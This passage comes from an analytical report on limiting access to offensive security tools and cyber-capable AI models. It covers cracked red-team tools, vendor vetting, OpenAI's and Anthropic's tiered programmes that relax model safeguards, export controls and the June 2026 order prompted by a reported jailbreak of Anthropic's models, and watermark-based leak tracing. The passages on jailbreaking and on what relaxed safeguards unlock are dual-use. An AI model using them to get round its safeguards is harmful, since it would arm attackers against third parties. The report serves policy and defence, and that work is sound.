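That last condition failed in September 2022. On 13 September, someone uploaded a genuine copy of version 1.2.2 to VirusTotal. According to Nayak, a Russian-speaking group called Molecules then removed the licence check. The cracked version spread through private Telegram groups, then reached the main criminal forums within about two weeks of the upload. SC Media's *Brute Ratel post exploitation kit shared in hacking forums* notes that the crack also took away Nayak's power to revoke licences, since a copy without the check doesn't need one.

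On 28 September, Nayak publicly accused MDSec of uploading the genuine copy. BushidoToken's *Brute Ratel cracked and shared across the Cybercriminal Underground*, a post on Thomas's blog, calls the accusation unfounded and disproven, and says nobody knows who uploaded the file. SOCRadar's *Brute Ratel C4 Toolkit Gets Cracked and Distributed Online* doesn't identify the uploader either. The two companies were competitors, which might explain the suspicion but isn't evidence for it. The leak may have been accidental, because defenders often submit unfamiliar files to VirusTotal to find out what they are.

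The crack led to less abuse than many people had feared. In *The Phantom Menace*, Gallagher examined detections by the security company Sophos from September 2022 to March 2023. Excluding tests and simulations, he found fewer than 20 detections of Brute Ratel in customers' systems, compared with thousands of Cobalt Strike. The attackers who used Brute Ratel were mostly well resourced and targeted specific organisations.

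Sophos can't count attacks that its products miss, and Nayak designed Brute Ratel to evade detection. Sophos's products also blocked some attempts as generic malware before they could identify the tool. But these problems are unlikely to explain the gap between fewer than 20 and thousands. Gallagher suggests that many criminals were content with the free copies of Cobalt Strike they already had, and that some disliked Brute Ratel's interface. The upload had also given security companies a full copy of Brute Ratel to study, which soon led to better defences at the organisations criminals most wanted to use it against.

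He thinks Nayak's later efforts against cracking may also have helped. Black-market prices give this some support. Criminal sellers asked $4,000 for a recent version of Brute Ratel, $1,000 more than Nayak charged, and a buyer who could easily pass the vetting would have had little reason to pay extra. Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, by contrast, were so common that Gallagher expected only inexperienced criminals to pay for one.

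### What stricter vetting costs

MDSec tries to close the gap that Conti's former members reportedly used. It asks each applicant for details of the registered company, its ultimate owner and where the software will be used, along with documents on the intended use. MDSec also meets most prospective buyers during a two-hour video demonstration of the product. Checking ownership makes it harder to pass off a new shell company as a consultancy, though a criminal could still pay someone with a clean record to act as the owner.

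MDSec doesn't offer trial copies of Nighthawk for customers' own machines because it regards them as one of the most likely ways for a tool to leak. Applicants who insist on a trial use the software in an isolated laboratory that MDSec runs. Paying customers download it through personal accounts that require a second proof of identity at login. MDSec wants to know which person took each copy, so it doesn't allow downloads with an API key, a string of characters that gives access to whoever holds it.

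These measures exclude some honest customers. MDSec sells at least three licences at a time, which rules out individuals, contractors and one-person red teams. People criticised this minimum on social media, but MDSec defends it as part of responsible distribution, since serious and established teams are easier to check. The company said it had begun selling Nighthawk only in 2021 and had seen no abuse of it. This is weak evidence that the vetting works, because it comes from the seller and covers a short period.

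### What OpenAI verifies and blocks

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber relaxes a model's safeguards in steps. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) set out three levels of access. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders could use the same model with fewer refusals for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches. A smaller group could preview GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised red teaming and penetration testing, which means attacking a system to test its defences.

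OpenAI illustrated the access levels with a flaw that was already public. When a user asked for a working exploit to check that a fix worked, the standard model refused or offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. When asked to run the exploit against a live website, it declined and offered to check the user's own systems instead, whereas GPT-5.5-Cyber set up the live attack.

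GPT-5.5's safeguards still blocked verified defenders from using it to steal passwords, evade detection, keep long-term access to a system, deploy malware or attack third parties. OpenAI said it hadn't meant the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

In August, OpenAI divided Daybreak into Blue and Red tiers (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). The higher tier came with the stronger model, according to Moon (2026), *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. By November, organisations in the Red tier needed a further approval to use the newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, according to TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026). OpenAI rates that model's cybersecurity risk as Critical, up from High for its predecessor.

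Many of the checks concern account security. Since 1 June, individuals who use OpenAI's most permissive cyber models have had to turn on phishing-resistant login protection, while organisations can instead confirm that their own login system provides it. Red-tier organisations must manage logins centrally and require more than a password. These rules address the problem Strategic Cyber had with the hacked police department, where someone else was posing as a genuine customer.

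Checking that a customer has permission to attack a particular target is harder. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. That helps if the tester names the right systems, but a dishonest tester can name somebody else's. OpenAI acknowledged in May that wider access would require more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

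### From Glasswing partners to Mythos applications

Anthropic started with the roughly 50 hand-picked organisations in Project Glasswing. A separate Cyber Verification Program relaxed the safeguards on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. On 6 October the company opened a larger programme with three tiers, all including Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

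*Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, explains that the new programme absorbed Glasswing. Higher tiers have fewer blocks and stricter identity and security requirements. Defense Access, which is also open to individual researchers, covers monitoring, responding to break-ins and analysing malware. Penetration testing and red teaming require Red Team Access, which is open only to organisations. Specialized Access is the next tier up.

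Members with Defense Access have until 15 December 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant login and stop using API keys. This ties use to a person, as with MDSec's downloads. If an employee pastes an API key into a shared file by mistake, anyone who finds it can use the account until somebody cancels the key.

| Access | Who can get it | What it allows | What it still blocks or withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
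| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Malware analysis, patch checks, test exploits in a controlled setting | Live attacks, password theft, hiding from defenders |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Approved organisations with central login | Offensive work such as simulated attacks | GPT-6 Cyber, without a further approval |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Verified individuals and organisations | Monitoring, incident response, malware analysis | Penetration testing and red teaming |
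| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Verified organisations only | Penetration testing and red teaming | Some work open only to Specialized Access |

Since November, Anthropic has offered Mythos 5.2 through the cyber programme, a similar one for life sciences, and the Claude Security scanning service. A company that wants the model for ordinary software work cannot get it and must use Fable or Opus. On 30 November Anthropic added verified security teams in the US public sector, who use the model through Amazon's government cloud, according to its announcement *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). Sometimes a government narrows the list of customers. In June 2026 the Trump administration had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*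 (2026).

### Who complains of being shut out

Open-source maintainers have one of the stronger complaints about restricted access. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) accepts that restricting the model is a practical response and welcomes the head start it gives defenders. But he points out that large companies depend on free software whose maintainers have no corporate security budget. The companies can use GPT-6 Cyber to look for flaws, while independent maintainers have to deal with whatever other people's tools find in their code.

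O'Shei attributes part of the problem to the price of "high-tier compliance contracts". Usage fees for GPT-6 Cyber are $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $100 per million of output. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40, the same as Fable, so Anthropic charges no premium for the restricted version. For a volunteer, the security requirements may be a bigger obstacle than the price.

Both developers offer help that doesn't require passing the highest level of vetting. OpenAI gives selected maintainers credits and conditional access to a tool that finds flaws and proposes patches. It has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for people who defend essential services (OpenAI, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). Anthropic (2026) launched free, regular scans for open-source projects in October, while admitting that Glasswing's partners had found many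 vulnerabilities without reducing cyber risk enough. Giving maintainers the model would therefore solve only part of their problem, because someone still has to confirm and fix the flaws it finds.

In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist David Lie argue that Mythos is probably weakest on software unlike its training material, such as industrial controls, medical devices and regional banking systems, but that an attacker who knew one of those fields could supply the missing expertise. Schneier and Lie want funded access for academics and specialists, because 50 companies can't replace the knowledge of a whole research community.

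A scanning service addresses this complaint less well, because it returns only the findings it was built to return. A specialist in medical devices may know which unusual behaviour would endanger a patient, and would need to steer the model towards it. Anthropic partly met Schneier and Lie's request six months after their essay, when it decided to admit individual researchers to Defense Access. A freelance penetration tester still can't get Red Team Access, much as a one-person red team can't buy Nighthawk.

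One reader replied that the essay ignored the risks of wider distribution, and asked what would happen when professors shared the model with their graduate students. Unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview within weeks of its release, even though its access list was short (Security Boulevard, 2026).

### How the risk grows with the number of customers

A simple model shows how much the length of the list matters. Suppose each customer has the same yearly probability *p* of leaking its access, and one customer's leak doesn't affect another's. The chance of at least one leak a year among *n* customers is:

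chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each customer has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the tool in a year, a vendor with 50 customers has a 39.5 per cent chance of at least one leak that year. With 1,000 customers, a leak is nearly certain. The table also includes the 350 customers that Brute Ratel had in May 2022, and shows how the chances would change if better vetting cut each customer's risk to a tenth.

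| Customers | 1% chance each | 0.1% chance each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 350 | 97.0% | 29.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |

Vetting that is right almost every time can still fail to prevent a leak when a seller has many customers. Shellter had vetted the buyer that leaked its tool in 2025. Nobody has measured how likely a tool is to leak from any one customer, and the risk is higher with careless customers than with careful ones. Leaks may also come in clusters, for example when one flaw in a login system exposes many customers at once.

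For software that customers download, the risk also accumulates over time, because one leaked copy is enough to give outsiders the software and the vendor can't take it back. If a vendor has 50 customers and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the software in any year, the chance of at least one leak within five years is 92 per cent. If each customer's yearly risk is only 0.1 per cent, the chance is still 22 per cent.

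A developer that hosts its model can close a leaked account. If it has 1,000 customers and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of leaking its account, it should expect about ten leaks a year. If it closes each leaked account after 14 days, outsiders have access for 140 of the year's 365,000 account-days, or about 0.04 per cent.

The percentage understates the exposure, because an outsider needs only one account. If the ten leaks fall at random through the year, at least one leaked account is open about 32 per cent of the time. If the developer takes 90 days to notice each leak, that rises to about 92 per cent. Cutting the response to one day lowers it to under 3 per cent without turning away any customers.

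A developer with a long customer list can therefore gain more from quick detection than from somewhat stricter vetting. In this example, halving the number of leaks reduces exposure by as much as halving the time each leaked account stays open, and the developer has more control over its own response than over its customers' conduct. But a thief keeps any working exploit the model wrote before the account was closed.

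## Export controls and government limits on access

Governments can overrule a seller's choice of customers, usually by requiring a licence for exports. In 2013, the about 40 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement on trade in weapons and dual-use goods, agreed to do this for some hacking tools. In June 2026, the US government did it for two of Anthropic's models.

### The Wassenaar entry on intrusion software

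Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of items subject to export controls, and each country writes the lists into its own law. The members added "intrusion software" after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents.

To meet the entry's definition, software must be specially designed or modified to avoid monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections. It must also extract or change data, or divert a program from its normal path so that it runs someone else's instructions. Most malware and many exploits fit this description.

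Members controlled the products used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, because that would have covered anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop. A spyware company would need a licence to export its control server, for example, but not the program installed on the victim's phone.

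Security researchers objected most to the control on technology, because "technology" in export law includes know-how. Someone who explained to a foreign software maker how to exploit a flaw in its product might be exporting technology for developing intrusion software. Happe and colleagues note that such rules hinder researchers who share details of flaws across borders and companies that pay outsiders to report them.

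The US Commerce Department's proposal of May 2015 confirmed these fears. It would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, and the department would normally have refused licences for tools with zero-day capabilities. Google warned that it might need thousands of licences just to discuss flaws by email and in its bug-tracking systems. The department received more than 260 comments, many of them hostile. It dropped the proposal that summer and in 2016 sought to renegotiate the entry itself.

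The members agreed on a narrower version in December 2017. It exempts technology that people share to disclose a flaw to those who can fix it, or to respond to an attack. It also exempts software that only installs updates the owner has authorised. For products still covered, "command and control" replaced the vaguer wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software.

The US finally adopted the controls in a rule that the Commerce Department issued in October 2021, effective March 2022. The rule requires a licence in principle but includes a broad exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. Leaving aside some special cases, the exception works as follows.

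| Buyer's country | Government buyer | Private buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Most US allies | No licence | No licence |
| Countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Licence | No licence |
| Countries such as China | Licence | Licence, except to disclose flaws or respond to attacks |
| Embargoed countries such as Iran | Licence | Licence |

The exception doesn't apply in any country if the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission. This is the only part of the rule that distinguishes red teams from criminals, and it depends on how well the seller vets its customers.

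### Little sign of reduced misuse

There is little evidence that any of these rules reduced misuse. Governments publish few details of the licences they grant or refuse, and nobody has a good count of abuses before and after the rules began. The available evidence comes from a handful of cases involving companies that sold to governments.

In 2016 Italy revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, a spyware company whose customer list had leaked the year before. In 2023, after the FinFisher group had collapsed, prosecutors in Munich charged four of its former managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. Export law can therefore hurt a vendor that has offices and bank accounts in a country willing to enforce it, but both companies' customers could look for another supplier.

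Governments can also license exports to customers who misuse them. Israel, which isn't a Wassenaar member but follows its lists, licensed NSO Group to export its Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists. The licensing system worked as designed, but the Israeli government and the victims disagreed about which customers were acceptable.

The rules do even less to stop ordinary criminals. A gang can download a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike without applying for a licence. US export rules also exclude software that its maker has published, so they don't restrict Metasploit, Sliver or AdaptixC2. Former Conti members reportedly bought Brute Ratel through fake US companies, which an official judging buyers by country would have considered low-risk.

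### The Pall Mall Process and sanctions on a broker

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to bring governments, companies and researchers together on the trade in commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 it produced a code of practice for states, which more than 20 governments endorsed. Under the code, governments should control exports, supervise their own use of such tools and avoid irresponsible vendors.

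Rules on government purchases could matter more than export rules for commercial spyware, because governments are its main customers and a vendor may change its conduct to keep their business. But the code is not binding, and Israel, home to several leading spyware companies, was not among the first countries to endorse it. A government's choice of vendors also doesn't deter criminals who use leaked tools.

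Sanctions can punish a broker in a country that will not cooperate. In February 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned Sergey Zelenyuk and his St Petersburg company Matrix LLC, which buys and sells zero-days under the name Operation Zero. The company had bought exploits that an executive stole from Trenchant, an American supplier to the US government and its allies. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that the sanctions also covered a company Zelenyuk controls in the United Arab Emirates, a second broker operating in the UAE and Uzbekistan, and a suspected member of the Trickbot crime gang.

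Sanctions freeze assets within US reach and bar Americans from doing business with the people named. Sanctioning the foreign companies makes it harder for Zelenyuk to trade through them, and banks outside the US often avoid sanctioned parties too. But Operation Zero paid its supplier in cryptocurrency, which gives banks fewer chances to intervene.

The sanctions came almost four years after the supplier first contacted Operation Zero. By then, according to US officials, Operation Zero had resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user. Sanctions can make later deals harder, but they can't recover exploits that have already been sold. These sanctions were the first use of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which covers significant thefts of trade secrets from Americans. The Act would not apply to a broker who bought the same exploit from the researcher who wrote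 it, though the US has other sanctions powers.

### The order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, a few days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent it an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, the letter covered any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the US.

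The US government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The government feared that hostile users could jailbreak the models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's account that Amazon raised concerns about jailbreaking and Anthropic failed to take them seriously. The letter itself cited the risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

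Anthropic replied that the method it had seen mostly involved asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. The company said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities, but it expected someone eventually would. It argued that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if applied as a general standard.

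Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders couldn't test its account because neither side published the full evidence. The government's general worry was reasonable, since only the safeguards separate Fable from Mythos. But it is harder to see why a jailbreak of Fable required withdrawing Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards, from customers Anthropic had vetted.

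Two days after the order, 54 security leaders and practitioners asked the government to lift it. The signatories included Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and Joe Levy, the chief executive of Sophos (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*). They wanted future risk assessments to be open and scientific, and warned that taking the best tools from defenders was dangerous while adversaries were advancing quickly.

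They also argued that other models could already identify insecure code, naming GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7. This is a good response to concerns about the jailbreak that Anthropic described, but a weaker one to fears that models will help write exploits or attack whole networks, because AISI found in July that open models still lagged at those tasks.

The shutdown was partial. By June about 200 organisations had access to the older Mythos Preview, and some kept it, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, an industrial security firm. This may be because the letter named only the two newer models. But ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

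On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. More than 100 companies and institutions regained access, according to a source quoted in the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed offline.

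The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release and planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity. The jailbreak that led to the order, as Anthropic described it, would probably score 0 on the company's own draft scale.

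Lutnick's second letter said that appropriate safeguards were now in place, but Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had addressed the original concerns. Without that information, outsiders can't judge whether the models became safer during the 19 days.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The order treated an answer sent over the internet as an export of the model. Commerce had previously taken nearly the opposite view of cloud software. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked it.

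The part of the order that covered foreigners inside the US relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the US as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt is such a release, because the user never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

The best argument for the government is that foreign customers could distil the model. Harvard Law Review compares this to reconstructing source code from a finished program, which engineers can sometimes do. The deemed-export rule excludes finished programs anyway, so the possibility of distillation arguably shouldn't make access to a model a controlled release either.

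The letter also applied to every foreign person in the world, though the rule it cited as its legal basis covers only military intelligence users from a set list of countries. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the letter.

Commerce didn't rely on its existing rule for intrusion software, which covers products "specially designed" for the purpose. That description fits Cobalt Strike far better than a general model whose attack skills came with its coding skills. A model trained for security work, such as GPT-6 Cyber, might fit it more closely. Either way, the June letter contained none of the older exemptions for disclosing flaws and responding to attacks, so a developer can't assume they will protect its customers.

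### Nationality and intent

Both the intrusion software rule and the June order sort users largely by country, which is weak evidence of what a person will do with a tool. The executive who sold Trenchant's exploits came from Australia, one of America's closest allies, and had worked for its signals intelligence agency. ENISA's staff were foreign but had a legitimate use for the model. An American criminal was not a foreign person under the order.

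A user's nationality is somewhat useful to know when the concern is misuse by a foreign state, because China or Russia can pressure companies and people under its control. But the developer needs to know who controls the user's organisation, and nationality is only a rough guide to that. Intelligence services can also work through front companies or stolen accounts in friendly countries.

Nationality is also hard to check. An internet address may show where a user is, but the order also covered foreigners living in the US. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that checking logins would not be enough, because companies build models into internal tools and automated agents. A foreign contractor might use Fable through such a tool without having an Anthropic account.

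The second letter dealt with this by approving whole organisations, including their foreign employees. In two weeks the government had moved from sorting people by nationality to something like Anthropic's existing vetting, although the government now controlled the list. A developer that knows which organisation is behind each request can carry out such an order much more selectively than one with millions of unverified users.

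The order was far more effective than any rule on sold software because Anthropic hosted its models and could withdraw them from hundreds of millions of people at once. An order to stop exporting Cobalt Strike would have left installed copies running.

The power to cut off a hosted model also makes a mistaken order more harmful. A red team that has installed Cobalt Strike can finish its work during a dispute between the vendor and the government, while Mythos 5's users lost access to the model without warning. An organisation that depends on a hosted model for defence needs a substitute ready.

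The order could not affect exploits that users had already saved or models that other developers had published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on such models work only at the right chokepoints. Withdrawing Mythos 5 again today would do little to stop someone who already has the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### A licensing system in practice

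Ten days before the June order, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that set up voluntary cooperation and disclaimed mandatory licensing. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. The administration had cleared a wider launch by 8 July. In early August it reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the executive order called for, but did not publish it.

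The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, because the executive branch now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is a liberal critic of the administration, and some of the abuses it describes are hypothetical, such as giving one political party a model before an election. Its main point doesn't depend on those examples, since two leading developers had held back models until the government approved.

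Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Such a review might have caught the order's problems. Members of Congress had already questioned this use of export powers in a letter of 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026).

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article for the legal site Lawfare, notes that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would affect bodies such as AISI, whose tests supply much of the public evidence on how fast rivals are catching up.

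Conner also wrote the think tank's article, where he accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model quickly. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do this, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic similarly said on the night of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

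## Marking each copy and tracing leaks

If a tool's maker puts a different number or pattern into every copy it sells, this watermark can show which customer had a leaked copy that turns up in an attack. Customers who know about the mark have a reason to guard their copies, since they could lose their licence and their reputation over a leak. The mark deters only customers with something to lose, so a front company set up to buy a single licence can ignore it. Investigators can also use the mark to link attacks that seem unrelated, even if they never learn the customer's name.

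### The number in Cobalt Strike

Fortra ties each Cobalt Strike licence to a four-byte number, which it calls the Customer ID and investigators usually call the watermark. The number comes with the customer's authorisation file. Since version 3.9, Cobalt Strike has copied it into beacons, the programs it generates to run on victims' machines. Cobalt Strike doesn't put the number into its network traffic, so a defender needs a copy of the beacon to read it. Fortra can then look up the customer, but outsiders can only check whether the number matches one from another beacon.

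Each time a customer runs the update program, Fortra's server issues a new file with a new number. A red team can therefore give each of its servers a different number, so that a defender who catches one operation can't use the number to find the others. This makes tracing harder for investigators, because two different numbers may belong to the same customer.

Cobalt Strike probably has a second mark, which Fortra didn't advertise. Hu (2022), in *Mining data from Cobalt Strike beacons*, analysed 128,340 beacons that the security company NCC Group had collected from over 24,000 servers. He noticed that the release notes sent to each installation had different spaces at the ends of lines, and that beacons contained a hash, a short code computed from that file. Fortra could use the hash to work out which installation had produced a beacon. In some pirated beacons the field was blank or missing,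 so at least some crackers had removed this mark too. A secret mark is more likely to survive a crack, though it does less to deter customers from leaking the program than a mark they know about.

### Marks that point to nobody

According to Hu, people who crack Cobalt Strike usually overwrite the watermark with a fixed value, so everyone who downloads that copy has the same watermark. In the break-ins his team investigated, the beacons had watermarks already known from other attacks. Investigators can therefore treat a common watermark as good evidence of crime, but it hardly helps them identify who committed it.

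Stevens (2021), in *1768.py Version 0.0.7*, built a small tool on this principle. He collected watermarks for a month and found one on 18 addresses, with 15 different encryption keys. He treats a watermark as more suspicious the more often it appears, and leaves out those seen only once because they might belong to red teams.

Investigators can learn little from a watermark that different copies of Cobalt Strike share, such as the value 1. Hunt.io's *Rare Watermark Links Cobalt Strike 4.10 Team Servers to Ongoing Suspicious Activity* associates this value with cracked or leaked copies and lists servers that use it with several versions of the program. Amnesty International reported the same value in 2020 in connection with the spyware FinSpy, but Hunt.io saw no link to FinSpy.

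Rare watermarks are harder to interpret. In November 2024 Hunt.io found the watermark 688983459 on a group of seven servers, some with web addresses that imitated known brands. The servers also shared an encryption key, so one operator probably ran them all. Criminals use such addresses to trick people, but red teams also use them in tests, and Hunt.io acknowledged that a rare watermark can come from either group. Fortra could have checked the number against its records, provided nobody had altered it.

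A criminal with a genuine copy gets a watermark that isn't on anybody's list. Hu reports that the Conti ransomware gang spent $60,000 to acquire a genuine copy, many times the list price, and attributes the high price to Fortra's vetting.

### One trail through four ransomware groups

In 2025 the security company Silent Push found the watermark 1473793097 in the Cobalt Strike beacons delivered by CountLoader, a program that installs other malware. The company's report, *CountLoader*, describes two other samples with the same watermark, from August 2024 and June 2025. Another researcher, Germán Fernández, had linked this watermark to a Qilin ransomware attack and to a second watermark, which appeared in Qilin and Black Basta attacks. Other investigators connected the second watermark to LockBit.

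Silent Push then looked for links that didn't depend on the watermarks. Two of the servers had presented the same encryption certificate within two days, and the attacker had named web addresses in the same pattern on both. Silent Push rates its confidence in the ransomware connection as medium-high in one part of its report and high in another.

On 8 February 2026 Silent Push flagged a new server it had found with the same method. On 20 April another security company, Check Point, reported that attackers using ransomware from a newer group, The Gentlemen, had controlled their Cobalt Strike beacons from that server. Silent Push's *No Place to Hide* concludes that a single affiliate, someone who carries out attacks for ransomware groups, had worked with all four groups over three years. The company's *What Recent Reporting Gets Right About The Gentlemen RaaS* says its customers had the server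 blocked 76 days before Check Point's report, though 8 February and 20 April are 71 days apart.

The company sells this blocking service, so it has an interest in presenting the trail as reliable. A broker who broke into networks and sold the access to all four groups would have left much the same trail. Silent Push allowed for this possibility in its 2025 report but described an affiliate in its 2026 posts. A defender who only wants to block the next server doesn't need to know which is right.

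NCC Group's *Popping Blisters for research* considers watermarks an unsound way to group attacks because people can change them, but Silent Push thinks they are unreliable in only a few cases, mainly cracked copies and attackers who share a licence file. A match on a rare watermark is a useful lead, but it needs independent evidence, such as the certificates in this case, because an attacker could copy another group's watermark to mislead investigators.

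### The Shellter Elite leak

The Shellter Project, which makes Shellter Elite, said its vetting had prevented misuse since it launched an earlier edition in February 2023. It released version 11.0 of Elite on 16 April 2025. By the end of the month criminals were using it to hide data-stealing malware from antivirus software, and in mid-May someone offered it for sale on a popular crime forum, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers use leaked Shellter tool* (2025).

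The security company Elastic connected the attacks through the expiry time of the user's licence, which the tool includes in every file it produces (Elastic Security Labs, *Taking SHELLTER*). Elastic compared five samples, which included three different data stealers and had start dates from 27 April to 27 May. All five had the same expiry time, 17 April 2026 at 19:17:24.055.

If Shellter generates a separate time for each licence, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. A day has 86.4 million milliseconds, so even two licences issued on the same day would hardly ever match. But Elastic didn't know how Shellter set the time. It wrote only that the time might be unique to each licence, and that this would support the idea of a single leaked copy. If Shellter had given every buyer of version 11.0 the same expiry time, the match would not have helped identify the customer.

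Shellter's account supports Elastic's inference. On 4 July, two days after Elastic published, Shellter confirmed that a recent customer had leaked its copy. If the licence ran for exactly a year, it began the day after version 11.0 came out, and criminals were using the copy ten days later.

The expiry time also limited how long the leaked copy would work. Elastic found 28 places where the program checked it, probably one for each licensed feature. The features would stop working after 17 April 2026 unless somebody removed the checks. Elastic also published a detection signature for that exact time, which let defenders recognise files made with this copy without blocking the work of Shellter's other customers.

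Shellter couldn't identify the customer until Elastic gave it samples, according to SecurityWeek's *Legitimate Shellter Pen-Testing Tool Used in Malware Attacks*. Shellter then denied the customer the next version, which was better at evading detection, including by Elastic's products. The customer would already have had that version if Shellter hadn't delayed the launch for unrelated personal reasons. On 10 July the company promised stronger copy protection, although it acknowledged nobody had broken the existing protection.

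The samples could be traced to a licence, but they couldn't show how the copy got out. Shellter said the customer had leaked it, SecurityWeek describes it as stolen, and TechRadar's *This top security platform is being hacked to carry out malware threats* calls the customer reckless or possibly malicious. The expiry time would be the same whether an employee sold the program or an intruder took it from the employee's laptop.

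### The dispute over late notice

Shellter thanked Elastic for the samples but criticized it for not sending them sooner. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Team Tool Developer Shellter Admits ‘Misuse’ by Adversaries* quotes Shellter's accusation that Elastic had known about the misuse for several months and put "publicity over public safety".

Elastic replied that it first noticed suspicious activity on 18 June and published within two weeks of establishing that the attackers were using Shellter. Its article dated the attacks to late April, but Elastic told CSO Online that this date came from information in files it had obtained in June (*Discovery of compromised Shellter security tool raises disclosure debate*). This explanation is reasonable, since investigators often date an attack long after it happened, and Shellter offered no evidence that Elastic knew earlier.

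Robert Beggs, who runs a Canadian incident response company and uses Shellter's products, also took Elastic's side. He told CSO Online that Elastic's whole aim is to detect tools like Shellter, and that a company selling an evasion tool must itself watch for misuse. In his view, makers of offensive and defensive products have no custom of warning each other privately before publishing.

Beggs is probably right that Elastic broke no accepted rule. But a private message in June could have helped Shellter find the customer up to two weeks earlier, and Elastic could still have published in July. Elastic had some reason to be cautious, since Shellter might have used the samples to make its next version harder to detect.

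The vendor had the customer records and the security company had the samples, so neither could trace the copy alone. A developer that marks its product should agree in advance on how marks will be reported by the companies likely to find the product in attacks. It can offer to look up the customer without asking how a company detected the tool, which removes part of the conflict.

### Three kinds of mark for AI models

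When a developer hosts a restricted model, its account logs record which customer sent each request and what the model answered. Customers can't alter the logs, because the developer keeps them on its own machines. If investigators recover an exploit from a victim's network, the developer can search the logs for the session that produced it.

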